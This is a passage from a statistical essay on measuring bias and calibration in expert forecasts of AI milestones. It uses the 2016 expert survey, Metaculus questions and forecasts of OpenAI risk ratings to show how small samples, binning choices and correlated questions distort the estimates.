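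Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, six and a half years after the forecasts. Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to build the system, he treated these tasks as feasible a year earlier and scored the forecasts at 5.5 years. To estimate how many tasks the experts had expected, he sorted them by eye into groups with rough probabilities: four tasks at 5%, fourteen at 15%, six at 30%, five at 55%, two at 80% and one at 90%. These add up to 9.35 expected tasks. The mean forecast is 9.35/32 = 0.292, the base rate is 10/32 = 0.3125, and the unconditional bias is −0.02.

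If the forecasts are calibrated and the tasks independent, the standard error of this bias is √Σp(1 − p)/N, which is 0.07. Chance alone could therefore easily produce the bias of −0.02, and could also produce one of −0.10 or +0.10. The same language models achieved several of the tasks, so the tasks were not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

The estimate also depends on choices that the standard error leaves out:

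| Forecasts and verdicts | Mean forecast | Base rate | Unconditional bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's rough groups, 10 tasks achieved | 0.29 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Straight lines between the median answers, 10 achieved | 0.29 | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Rounded down to 10%, 50% or 90%, 10 achieved | 0.21 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
| Levermore's rough groups, 7 achieved | 0.29 | 0.22 | +0.07 |
| Levermore's rough groups, 15 achieved | 0.29 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

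The last two rows use the ends of Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks achieved. Some tasks were hard to judge because he could see only what laboratories had disclosed. Changing one verdict moves the estimated bias by 1/32, or about 0.03, which is more than the estimate itself. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the same tasks separately and, unlike Levermore, gave AI credit for the high-school essay.

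Levermore used the rounded forecasts for his Brier score. If experts gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he counted their forecast at 5.5 years as 10%, although their probability by then was higher. As he acknowledges, this makes the experts seem more conservative than they were. The rounding alone accounts for about eight percentage points of apparent underestimation.

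He first published a Brier score of 0.19 and raised it to 0.21 after changing his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining a game. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because the forecast was 50%. The other change raised that task's squared error from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks.

The experts' score of 0.21 is barely better than the 0.215 a forecaster would get by giving every task the base rate of 31%. If we interpolate between the median answers with straight lines, the experts score 0.216, which is slightly worse. The base rate is known only in hindsight, but the comparison shows that the forecasts were not accurate even though their average error was small.

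Levermore also tested whether the experts would have done better by being more or less optimistic overall. Their Brier score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. With straight-line interpolation the differences are smaller, but both shifts still score worse (about 0.23 and 0.25) than the original forecasts (0.216). The test supports the finding of little unconditional bias. It can't detect a conditional bias, because it moves all the dates in the same direction.

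In another test, he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got a score of 0.31, compared with the experts' 0.21. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. The average over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts is 0.27, so the experts still did better than the average shuffle, but by a smaller margin than his single shuffle suggests.

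Alexander counted dates instead of calculating a score, and found that the experts' 50% dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six. He doubts that this was skill, because when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording, nine milestones came earlier than the experts' 50% dates and none came later. Some of the nine had already happened when the survey took place. He suggests that respondents name a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard task, whatever the current year. If so, the 2016 answers were accurate partly by luck.

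### How the wording changed the forecasts

The bias of −0.02 comes from answers to one wording of the survey's questions. Other respondents gave probabilities for fixed years instead, as in the later rounds. For a song good enough to reach the US top forty, the median probability at 10 years was 50% under the wording that Levermore scored and 27.5% with fixed years. That difference of 22.5 percentage points is about ten times the unconditional bias that Levermore's figures imply.

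Levermore checked ten of the narrow tasks and found that asking about fixed years produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two. If fixed-year answers are later on average, scoring them would make the experts seem to have underestimated AI progress by more. Levermore could not score them in 2023 because the earliest fixed date was ten years after the survey.

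The ten-year mark passed in the summer of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a new scoring since. Scoring the forecasts at ten years would be a harder test than scoring them at 5.5 years. The experts' median answers gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of success within ten years, and straight-line interpolation gives an expected total of about 18 successes. Levermore's verdicts describe AI as it was in February 2023, so they can't be used as the ten-year outcomes.

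### Bins

The conditional part requires an estimate of how often events happen at each forecast probability. The oldest method sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and compares the mean forecast in each bin with the event frequency. If bin k contains n_k of the N questions, then

reliability = Σ (n_k/N) × (mean forecast in bin k − event frequency in bin k)²

The method needs no assumption about the shape of the relationship, only that events in the same bin have roughly the same chance of happening. Its results are easy to explain. But the analyst has to choose the bins, and with few questions that choice can determine the result.

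The reliability estimate depends on how the analyst bins the forecasts. For the 32 tasks, with forecasts from straight-line interpolation, reliability is 0.025 with five equal bins, 0.041 with four equal bins, and 0.014 with the divisions Levermore used when he counted forecasts, at 10%, 50% and 90%. An analyst could honestly report any of the three. With five equal bins, the events forecast at between 20% and 40% happened a third of the time, about as often as forecast. With four, none of the events forecast at between 25% and 50% happened.

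Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, found the same instability in 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger. Plots with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin did not solve the problem, which can persist in large datasets. In a milder case, Merkle and Hartman found that using bins of 0.05 instead of 0.1 changed their calibration measure by about 0.02. Wide bins also stop the parts of Murphy's three-part split from adding up to the Brier score, because the split is exact only if all the forecasts in a bin are equal.

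### The linear slope

A straight line needs no bins. The analyst regresses the outcomes on the forecasts,

event frequency = a + b × forecast

and b, the covariance of forecasts and outcomes divided by the variance of the forecasts, is the linear calibration slope.

For the 32 tasks, the covariance is 0.0256 and the variance of the forecasts is 0.0520, so the slope is 0.49. The experts' Brier score of 0.216 consists of 0.001 for unconditional bias, 0.013 for linear conditional bias and 0.202 for the remainder. Nearly all of the score would have remained after the best straight-line correction, because the forecasts were only weakly correlated (0.24) with whether AI achieved the tasks.

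A slope of 0.49 suggests forecasts that were too extreme, but its standard error is 0.36, so a slope of 1 is quite possible. The standard error grows as the forecasts become more alike. If experts give nearly every question the same probability, even a large set of questions provides almost no information about how the frequency of events changes with the forecast.

The straight line can also produce impossible probabilities. With a slope of 1.5 and a mean forecast and base rate both at 50%, it turns a forecast of 90% into 110%. It cannot fit a curved relationship between forecasts and outcomes either.

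### Logistic recalibration

Logistic recalibration fits the line on log-odds, which keeps every result between 0 and 1:

log(q/(1 − q)) = α + β × log(f/(1 − f))

Here f is the forecast and q is the estimated chance of the event. Calibrated forecasts have α = 0 and β = 1. As with the linear slope, a β below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. Baron and colleagues' formula is the special case where α = 0, with β written as a.

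The same forecasts give different slopes on the two scales. For the average of two forecasters with one clue each, the linear slope was 1.47 and the slope on log-odds is exactly 2. If an analyst reports "a slope of 1.5" without naming the scale, the reader can't tell how strong a correction it implies.

For the survey's 32 tasks, α is −0.31 and β is 0.47, with a standard error of 0.32 for β. Because α is only the log-odds of an event at a forecast of 50%, its negative value does not show that the experts expected too much of AI overall. Their mean forecast was slightly too low. To estimate the average error on the log-odds scale, the analyst fixes β at 1 and fits α alone. This gives +0.17, meaning that the forecasts needed to go up.

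The slope probably reflects the experts' views of particular fields as well as any general overconfidence. Of the seven tasks with forecasts between 50% and 80%, AI had not achieved four: StarCraft, Angry Birds, a test of quick learning on Atari games, and folding laundry. Among the tasks with forecasts of 24% or less, AI had achieved six, including transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that progress had been faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics. Underestimating progress in some fields and overestimating it in others flattens the slope, as in the invented example of benchmarks and adoption, even if the experts are not overconfident in general.

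Open Philanthropy used the logistic method on a series of AI questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020, before the tournament that was the main subject of its analysis. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts took part, and 23 yes/no questions had settled. The estimate of 1/β, the inverse of the slope, was 0.483, with a 95% interval from 0.145 to 1.001. This puts the slope at about 2.1, with an interval from 1.0 to 6.9, which suggests timid forecasts.

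The interval is too wide to support a correction. If α is zero, a slope of 2.1 raises a 70% forecast to 85%. The low end of the interval leaves it at 70%, and the high end raises it to 99.7%. Open Philanthropy called this very weak evidence of underconfidence. The 2016 survey provides equally weak evidence of the opposite, that forecasts were too extreme.

Logistic recalibration assumes a straight line on the log-odds scale and can't use forecasts of 0% or 100% directly, because their log-odds are infinite. The analyst must drop these forecasts or move them inwards, for example to 1% and 99%, and the estimated slope may depend on the values chosen. There is also no finite slope if every event forecast above some probability happened and none below it did. This can occur by chance with 20 or 30 questions, and even when it doesn't, a small number of questions tends to exaggerate the estimated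 slope.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm fits it by sorting the questions by forecast and pooling neighbours where the lower forecast has the higher event frequency. Each pool gets its joint frequency, and the pooling continues until the frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

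Of the 32 tasks, 13 had a forecast of 14%, and AI had achieved four of them, or 31%. Another eight had forecasts from 20% to 50%, and AI had achieved two of them, or 25%. Because the higher forecasts had the lower success rate, the procedure ends up pooling all 21 tasks at 6/21, or 29%. The result has four levels: 0% for forecasts below 10%, 29% for those from 14% to 50%, 50% for those from 54% to 80%, and 100% for the forecast of 90%.

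Dimitriadis and colleagues base their reliability diagrams on this procedure because it chooses the bins automatically, so two analysts with the same data get the same diagram. No other bins with rising frequencies would give a lower Brier score. They measure miscalibration as the drop in Brier score when the fitted frequencies replace the forecasts. For the 32 tasks, the score falls from 0.216 to 0.181, so the miscalibration is 0.036. The diagram also shows the direction of the error. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023), two of four sets of solar flare forecasts had curves below the diagonal, meaning flares happened less often than forecast.

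The estimated miscalibration of 0.036 is more than twice the 0.014 that the linear split attributes to the two biases together. Some of the difference may reflect a real curve in the relationship, but much of it is probably chance, because isotonic regression fits the data very closely. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the fitted values always have zero calibration error on the questions used to fit them, so perfect calibration on those questions is no evidence that the correction will work on new ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues add bands that show how far the curve would stray from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were calibrated, but the calculation assumes that the questions are independent or at least interchangeable.

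The assumption that frequencies rise with the forecasts can fail too. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of such methods, warns that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results in that case. The assumption could fail for AI milestones if experts gave high probabilities to tasks in a field that stalled and low ones to tasks in a field that advanced quickly. Isotonic regression would then pool the two groups and hide the reversal.

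### Comparing the four estimates

The table gives the chance of success that each method assigns to a task at three of the survey's forecasts:

| Method | Forecast of 14% (13 tasks) | Forecast of 54% (4 tasks) | Forecast of 90% (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins divided at 10%, 50% and 90% | 30% | 43% | 100% |
| Linear slope | 24% | 44% | 61% |
| Logistic recalibration | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| Isotonic regression | 29% | 50% | 100% |

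All four methods raise the 14% forecast and lower the 54% forecast. Their results differ widely at 90%, where the only task is winning the World Series of Poker, which AI had achieved. Based on this one success, bins and isotonic regression raise the forecast to 100%. The two lines extrapolate from the lower forecasts and reduce it by more than 20 points.

With so few questions, logistic recalibration is the most reasonable main estimate, because it has only two parameters and can't produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. The linear slope is worth reporting too, since only that slope shows how much of the Brier score the conditional bias accounts for. Isotonic regression is more useful for checking for bends in the calibration curve, though it becomes a serious alternative when there are hundreds of questions. Bins are still good for showing readers the data, if the analyst chose them before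 seeing the outcomes and reports the number of questions in each.

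## What small samples and linked questions do to the estimates

Estimates of bias from a small set of questions have a wide margin of error. A small set also makes the squared bias terms in the Brier score too large on average, so a forecaster with no bias appears to have some. Links between questions widen the margin further, because fifty milestones that depend on the same few advances in AI provide much less information than fifty independent ones.

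### Why squared biases come out too large

The unconditional bias itself has no such tendency. If a calibrated forecaster answers many sets of questions, her estimated bias is positive for some sets and negative for others, and it averages zero. But the square of the estimate is never negative, so its average is above zero. The rule is the one behind the split of the Brier score, that the mean of a squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance:

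expected square of the estimated bias = (true bias)² + sampling variance of the estimate

For the 32 tasks from the 2016 expert survey that Levermore (2023) scored, the standard error of the unconditional bias was 0.07, so its sampling variance was 0.0048. Even a calibrated forecaster would therefore show a squared bias of 0.0048 on average. The experts' estimated bias was −0.02, which has a square of only 0.0004. Subtracting the sampling variance to correct for sampling error leaves −0.004. A true squared bias can't be negative, but a negative estimate means that the data contain no sign of bias beyond what chance would produce.

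That standard error, √Σp(1 − p)/N, assumes that the forecasts are right, which suits a test of whether they are calibrated. An analyst who wants a margin of error around the estimated bias can't assume this, but can divide the standard deviation of the errors by √N instead. With straight-line interpolation between the experts' answers, this gives a standard error of 0.08 for the 32 tasks and a 95% interval for the bias from about −0.19 to +0.14.

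Chance also inflates the estimate of linear conditional bias, by the variance of the forecasts times the squared standard error of the slope. For the 32 tasks, this is 0.052 × 0.36², or about 0.007. The measured linear conditional bias was 0.013, so chance could account for about half of it.

### The excess in reliability

An analyst who estimates reliability with bins gets an excess from every bin. Suppose bin k contains n_k of the N questions, all with the forecast p_k, and the forecasts are right. The event frequency in the bin varies around p_k with a variance of p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k. The bin's weight in the reliability is n_k/N, so n_k cancels:

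expected reliability of a calibrated forecaster = (1/N) × Σ p_k(1 − p_k), summed over the bins

The excess therefore grows with the number of bins and shrinks as the total number of questions increases. It does not depend on how the questions are distributed among the bins.

Levermore gave the 32 tasks six rough probabilities. Summing p(1 − p) over those six gives 0.88, and dividing by 32 gives an expected reliability of 0.028 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Five equal bins with straight-line forecasts give almost the same value, which also rounds to 0.028. The experts' measured reliability with those five bins was 0.025, so they appeared slightly less miscalibrated than a perfectly calibrated forecaster would on average.

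The next table shows how the excess falls as the number of questions rises, for a calibrated forecaster who gives equal numbers of forecasts at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. All her true biases are zero.

| Independent questions | Standard error of the unconditional bias | Expected squared bias | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
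| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

With ten questions she appears as miscalibrated as someone whose every forecast is 29 percentage points off.

The excess also makes recalibration look more useful than it is, because the event frequencies that would replace the forecasts partly reflect chance variation that won't recur. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) concludes that the split computed from a sample gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach.

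### Correcting the three-part split

*A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the usual estimates overstate reliability, understate uncertainty, and can err in either direction on resolution. They understate uncertainty because analysts calculate the base rate from the same outcomes they compare with it. With N outcomes, the estimate of uncertainty is on average (N − 1)/N times the true value.

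Their correction subtracts an estimate of chance variation from the reliability. A bin of n questions, m of which had a "yes" outcome, contributes m(n − m)/(n(n − 1)), and the estimate is the sum of these contributions divided by N. The correction also multiplies the uncertainty by N/(N − 1) and adjusts the resolution so that the three parts still give the same Brier score.

For the 32 tasks, the correction removes most of the apparent miscalibration:

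| Bins | Usual reliability | Corrected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal bins | 0.025 | −0.014 |
| Four equal bins | 0.041 | 0.009 |
| Divisions at 10%, 50% and 90% | 0.014 | −0.002 |

The three choices of bins still give different corrected values, but these values lie on both sides of zero, as they would if the experts were calibrated.

Ferro and Fricker also proved that no split of this kind can be free of bias. For example, a bin with a single question has only one yes/no outcome, and the average of any number calculated from that outcome is a straight-line function of the event's probability p. The variance p(1 − p) is a curve, so no formula can estimate it without bias for every p. The correction therefore skips bins with one question, such as the bin holding the five-bin set's only forecast between 60% and 80%, and leaves their excess in place. A small sample may have several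 such bins.

Removing bias from an estimate often makes it more variable. Siegert (2018), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, measured this effect with artificial forecasts whose true reliability he knew. Events had probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The forecasts matched these probabilities, except that the 55% events were forecast at 100%, so the true reliability was 0.034. Across 100 samples of 250 forecasts each, the usual estimate of reliability was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0012. The correction raised the variance by only about half a percent, and the average squared error fell by 5%. For the uncertainty component of the Brier score, the added variance slightly outweighed the reduction in bias.

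With 250 forecasts, chance variation mattered more than the excess. The standard deviation of the reliability estimate was 0.012, about a third of the true value. The excess matters more in small samples. With the same six forecasts but only 32 questions, the formula for bins gives an expected excess of 0.034, as large as the true reliability.

Siegert's main contribution is a way to calculate the variances from a single set of forecasts. Each part of the split depends on a few totals for each bin: the number of questions, the number of events and the sum of the forecasts. He works out how a small change in each total would alter the result, and combines this with how much the totals vary and how they vary together. In his experiment, intervals of two standard deviations contained the true values in 91 to 97 of the 100 trials. The method is approximate, becomes less accurate when there are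 few questions, and assumes that the questions are independent.

He also applied the correction to ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden. Even with more than 3,000 forecasts, it cut the estimated reliability from 0.0009 to 0.0004, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. Measuring the calibration error of very nearly calibrated forecasts requires enormous samples.

A corrected value can also be impossible, like the negative reliabilities for the 32 tasks. Siegert suggests limiting the correction just enough to keep every part within its permitted range. This makes the numbers easier to present, but an analyst who wants to average results over several surveys should keep the negative values, since setting them to zero would bring back part of the upward bias.

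### How many questions are enough

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.46, as they did for the 32 tasks, an analyst needs about 85 independent questions for an unconditional bias of ten percentage points to be twice its standard error. For a bias of five points, the analyst needs about 340.

Rare events require more questions than these totals suggest, because most of the information comes from the few events that happen. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, derived an exact formula for the sampling variance of the Brier score and approximations for the skill score. In their simulations, it took a few hundred forecasts to show that forecasts of infrequent events had any skill.

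Suppose AI reaches 5% of a list of far-fetched milestones by their dates. A calibrated forecaster who knows something about which are more likely gives 20% to one sixth of them and 2% to the rest. Her expected Brier score is 0.043, compared with 0.0475 for someone who gives every milestone 5%. With 50 questions, AI reaches only two or three milestones on average, and one surprise among the 2% forecasts can hide her advantage. She needs about 500 questions before her expected advantage is twice its standard error.

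Bradley, Hashino and Schwartz (2003), in *Distributions-oriented verification of probability forecasts for small data samples*, compared bins with a statistical model of the relationship between forecasts and outcomes. The model often improved the estimates, mostly by reducing their bias, and it helped most with rare events and with samples of a few hundred forecasts or fewer. It reduced chance variation only slightly, and only in very small samples. This supports using logistic recalibration instead of bins for AI milestones, but no method can make up for the missing questions.

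### Counting successes exactly

A simpler test of the unconditional bias needs no approximation. If the questions are independent and the forecasts are right, the number of events that happen follows the Poisson binomial distribution, which works like coin tossing with a different coin for each question. The analyst builds it up one question at a time. If P(k) is the chance of k successes so far, then after adding a question with forecast p it becomes

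new P(k) = P(k) × (1 − p) + P(k − 1) × p

Once she has included every question, she adds up the chances of all results at least as extreme as the actual one.

Levermore counted ten successes among the 32 tasks. Under his rough probabilities, calibrated forecasts would produce ten or more almost half of the time. A test that allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side would reject the forecasts only if AI had achieved four tasks or fewer, or 15 or more. So the experts' probabilities could have been too high or too low by an average of 13 percentage points without failing the test.

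The same reasoning applies to a single bin. *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams* introduces "consistency bars", which show the range of event frequencies that calibrated forecasts would produce in each bin. Four successes among the survey's 13 tasks at 14% is more than expected, but a calibrated forecaster would see four or more in about 10% of such sets.

A count of the milestones reached can't reveal a conditional bias, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. To test the calibration slope, the analyst can use the forecast probabilities to simulate thousands of sets of outcomes, fit a slope to each set, and check how often it is at least as far from 1 as the slope fitted to the actual outcomes.

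### Three forecasts about OpenAI's risk ratings

Three questions from a 2025 forecasting survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, show what a very small set can reveal. OpenAI rates the dangerous capabilities of its models on a scale from low to critical. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts that the ratings would rise during the year, and all three did:

| Risk area | Change in rating | Forecast | Outcome |
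|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | 1 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | 1 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | 1 |

The mean forecast is 0.52 and the base rate is 1, so the unconditional bias is −0.48. The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would give. Taken at face value, these results mean the forecasters greatly underestimated how fast the risks would grow.

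If the forecasts were right and the questions independent, the chance of three successes was 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or 12%. The chances of two, one and no successes were 41%, 37% and 10%. All four chances are above 5%, so no outcome could have led an analyst to reject the forecasts at the usual threshold. The normal approximation is misleading here because the bias is 1.76 standard errors below zero, and a normal curve gives only a 4% chance of a bias that low.

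The questions were probably not independent either. One company assigned all three ratings under one set of rules, and Epoch AI notes that the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings both depend heavily on coding and computer-use skills. If the ratings were linked as closely as the forecasts allow, all three would rise together 30% of the time. The evidence of underestimation is therefore even weaker than it seems from the 12%.

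The conditional bias can't be estimated because the outcomes don't vary. The covariance of forecasts and outcomes is zero, so the linear slope is zero too, and the split attributes 0.024 of the Brier score to linear conditional bias. The slope would be zero for any three unequal forecasts of events that all happened, so it isn't evidence that these forecasts were much too extreme. Logistic recalibration has no finite solution for these outcomes.

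The survey also asked whether the rating for persuasion would rise. The median forecast was 40%, but the question had no outcome because OpenAI removed that category. If OpenAI had kept the category without raising the rating, the unconditional bias over four questions would have been −0.26.

### What a simulation of 64 questions could rule out

Metaculus used simulation to assess a larger set, the 64 yes/no questions about AI that had resolved on its platform. Its Community Prediction, a time-averaged median of users' forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.207. An earlier analysis of a small subset had found a score of 0.237 and called the performance "near chance".

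To see how much luck could affect the score, Metaculus simulated the outcomes many times, assuming that the questions were independent and that each event's true probability was the community's average forecast. The simulated scores were worse than the actual score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the actual score was somewhat poor for a calibrated forecaster but not unusual.

The simulation therefore could not rule out calibration. Metaculus says the result doesn't show calibration either, and that 64 questions are too few to decide. Its calibration plot was also consistent with calibration, since about half of the 50% intervals crossed the diagonal, as they should for calibrated forecasts.

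A test based on the total Brier score also misses some biases completely. If a forecaster says f when the event's true chance is q, her score differs on average from the one she would expect if her forecasts were right by

(q − f) × (1 − 2f)

A timid forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 90% expects a score of 0.24 and gets a better one, 0.18, so looking for unusually bad scores will not detect her bias. The expression can also average zero when there is a large unconditional bias. In the earlier example of a forecaster who was 20 points too low on every question, ten forecasts were 0.2 and ten were 0.8. His Brier score was 0.16, exactly what a calibrated forecaster would expect from the same forecasts. The Poisson binomial test would be more useful in his case. His forecasts implied ten successes and 14 occurred, and under the test the chance of a result at least that high is about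 2%.

Metaculus had a stronger case against the claim of "near chance". Always saying 50% scores 0.25 and guessing at random scores 0.33 on average, both clearly worse than 0.207. But always forecasting the base rate could have done almost as well. If 30% of the 64 events had happened, for example, that strategy would have scored 0.21. The questions also covered funding, legislation and company strategy as well as AI capabilities, so even a precise estimate from this set would not isolate bias about the speed of AI progress.

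### When questions move together

All of these calculations treat each question as independent evidence. Milestone questions are rarely independent, because one strong model can pass several benchmarks in the same month, and a chip shortage could delay progress on all of them. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability.

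Suppose the errors on every pair of questions have the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent questions. The effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, is

effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Questions | Effective sample size with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 |
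| 32 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

However many questions there are, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent questions, which is 10 in this case. Going from 50 questions to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than one and a half independent questions.

Even a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to substantial swings in AI progress. Suppose each milestone on a list has a 50% chance over the long run, but a 66% chance in a fast year and a 34% chance in a slow one, and both kinds of year are equally common. The correlation between any two outcomes in the same year is then 0.16²/0.25, or about 0.1. A forecaster who can't tell in advance which kind of year is coming, and who says 50% every time, is calibrated over the long run. Yet in any one year her forecasts will appear too low or too high by about 16 percentage points, however many questions she answers.

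Adding questions from other years helps much more than adding questions from the same year. Fifty questions spread evenly over five years, with a correlation of 0.1 within each year and none between years, count as about 26 independent questions, compared with 8.5 if they all came from one year. The 2016 survey's tasks all had the same scoring date. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the unconditional bias would double from 0.07 to 0.14.

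A fast or slow year distorts the estimate of conditional bias less than the estimate of unconditional bias. If the year moves every probability by the same amount, the linear calibration slope doesn't change. A surge in one field distorts the slope more, especially if experts gave most milestones in that field low probabilities.

More forecasters can't make up for too few independent questions. If a thousand experts answer the same ten questions, the estimate of their bias still depends on only ten outcomes. *Forecasting AI Progress* calculated intervals for its respondents' combined forecast by resampling the respondents 10,000 times. Such intervals show how the forecast might have differed with other respondents, but not how a measured bias might have differed with other milestones or in another year.

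### Forecasts repeated over time

Another kind of dependence arises when successive forecasts resemble each other, as daily forecasts do. Ignoring this dependence makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small. In *Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score*, Wilks (2010) derived corrections based on effective sample size and found that the problem gets worse as forecasts become more accurate and events become rarer. The variance of the skill score was less sensitive to this dependence than the variance of the Brier score.

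If the correlation is r between neighbouring errors, r² between errors two steps apart, and so on, a long series of N forecasts has an effective sample size of about N(1 − r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.5, fifty forecasts count as about 17. Because the correlation fades as the errors get further apart, the effective sample size keeps growing with the length of the series, whereas adding milestones for the same year only raises it to a ceiling.

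Daily forecasts on a single question are a more extreme case because they all have the same outcome. Merkle and Hartman analysed tournament data with 8,968 daily forecasts per system but only 76 questions, which were open for an average of 118 days. The effective sample size for estimating bias is therefore at most 76, and it would be smaller if the questions were linked.

### Few sources behind the record

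Questions about different AI systems can also share a measuring method. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026. The audit's 71 quantitative results came from 16 sources, but 52 of them (73%) came from one programme at METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Costa summed the squares of the sources' shares to get 0.542. The inverse of that sum is 1.85, so by this measure the results were as concentrated as if they had come from fewer than two equally large sources.

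METR's 52 results are useful, but Costa points out that they are not independent replications, because they share tasks, procedures and modelling choices. A change to the method can therefore alter many results at once. For seven systems that METR measured with both its original and revised test suites, a doubling of the original measurement corresponded on average to a 2.3-fold increase in the revised one. If forecasters had answered a dozen questions about these measurements, a revision like this could have changed several outcomes together.

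The figure of 1.85 measures how concentrated the sources are, not how strongly their errors correlate, so it is not an effective sample size for milestone questions. Costa also selected the AI systems for the audit, so the percentages describe that collection rather than all published evaluations. An analyst should still record which organisation and test supplied each outcome, because she needs this to group the questions.

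### Resampling whole groups

Analysts often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing questions at random, with repeats, and recalculating the result each time. Metaculus used it for 88 AI questions with numerical answers. The forecasts had an average error score of 0.096, versus 0.172 for a uniform guess, and the bootstrap put the chance of doing as badly as the guess below 0.1%. Drawing questions one by one treats them as independent, so the true chance is probably higher.

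The cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of linked questions rather than single questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to 20 milestones, four on each of five benchmarks. AI reaches all four milestones on two of the benchmarks, three on the next, one on the next, and none on the last. That is 12 of 20, or 60%, so the unconditional bias is −0.10. Drawing single questions gives a standard error of 0.11, while drawing whole benchmarks gives 0.18. The 0.18 is still too small, because the bootstrap underestimates variation when there are few groups. Multiplying it by √(5/4) to allow for having only five benchmarks gives 0.20.

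For the 2016 survey, allowing for links between tasks in the same field raises the standard error only slightly, from 0.08 to about 0.09. This calculation sorts the 32 tasks into six fields: language and speech; images; games; robotics; mathematics, code and science; and writing, questions and music. Six groups are too few to rule out stronger links. Because all the tasks have the same scoring date, grouping them in any way also can't show whether those years were unusually fast or slow for AI as a whole.

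### Partial pooling

Experts may be too optimistic about one field and too pessimistic about another, so an analyst may want a separate bias for each. But a separate estimate from three or eight questions is mostly noise, while a single estimate for all the fields hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. The estimate for a field with n questions is

overall bias + w × (field's own bias − overall bias), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

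Here σ² is the variance of the errors within a field, and τ is the standard deviation of the true biases between fields. The more questions a field has, the less its estimate moves toward the overall bias. If the true biases hardly differ between fields, τ is small and every estimate moves close to the overall bias.

In the 2016 survey, σ² is about 0.22. The differences between the six fields are only slightly larger than chance would produce, which gives a τ of about 0.07. The pooled estimates are therefore much less dramatic than the separate ones:

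| Field | Tasks | Separate bias | Partially pooled bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and speech | 6 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Images | 3 | −0.32 | −0.05 |
| Games | 8 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| Robotics | 3 | +0.26 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 5 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Writing, questions and music | 7 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

These 32 outcomes are weak evidence for Levermore's view that AI advanced faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics, although the separate figures seem to support it and it may well be true. In robotics, for example, the separate bias of +0.26 comes from three tasks that AI had not achieved, with forecasts of 50%, 14% and 14%. If those forecasts were right, AI would fail to achieve all three tasks 37% of the time.

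The pooled figures depend heavily on τ, and six fields are too few to estimate it precisely. If the true biases differed between fields by 0.15 instead of 0.07, the estimate for games would rise to +0.07 and the one for writing, questions and music would fall to −0.10. An analyst should report results for several values of τ, and could use other surveys of the same fields to narrow the range.

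## Questions that are still open or cannot be settled cleanly

The calculations so far assume that every question has a clear outcome. Many AI questions have none, because their deadlines have not passed or because the test meant to settle them changed or disappeared. Leaving these questions out can create a false bias several times larger than the sampling errors in a typical set of questions.

### Why early outcomes are mostly successes

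A question about whether AI will reach a milestone by 2030 can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but it usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. An analyst who collects the resolved questions in 2027 will therefore find the early successes but few, if any, of the failures.

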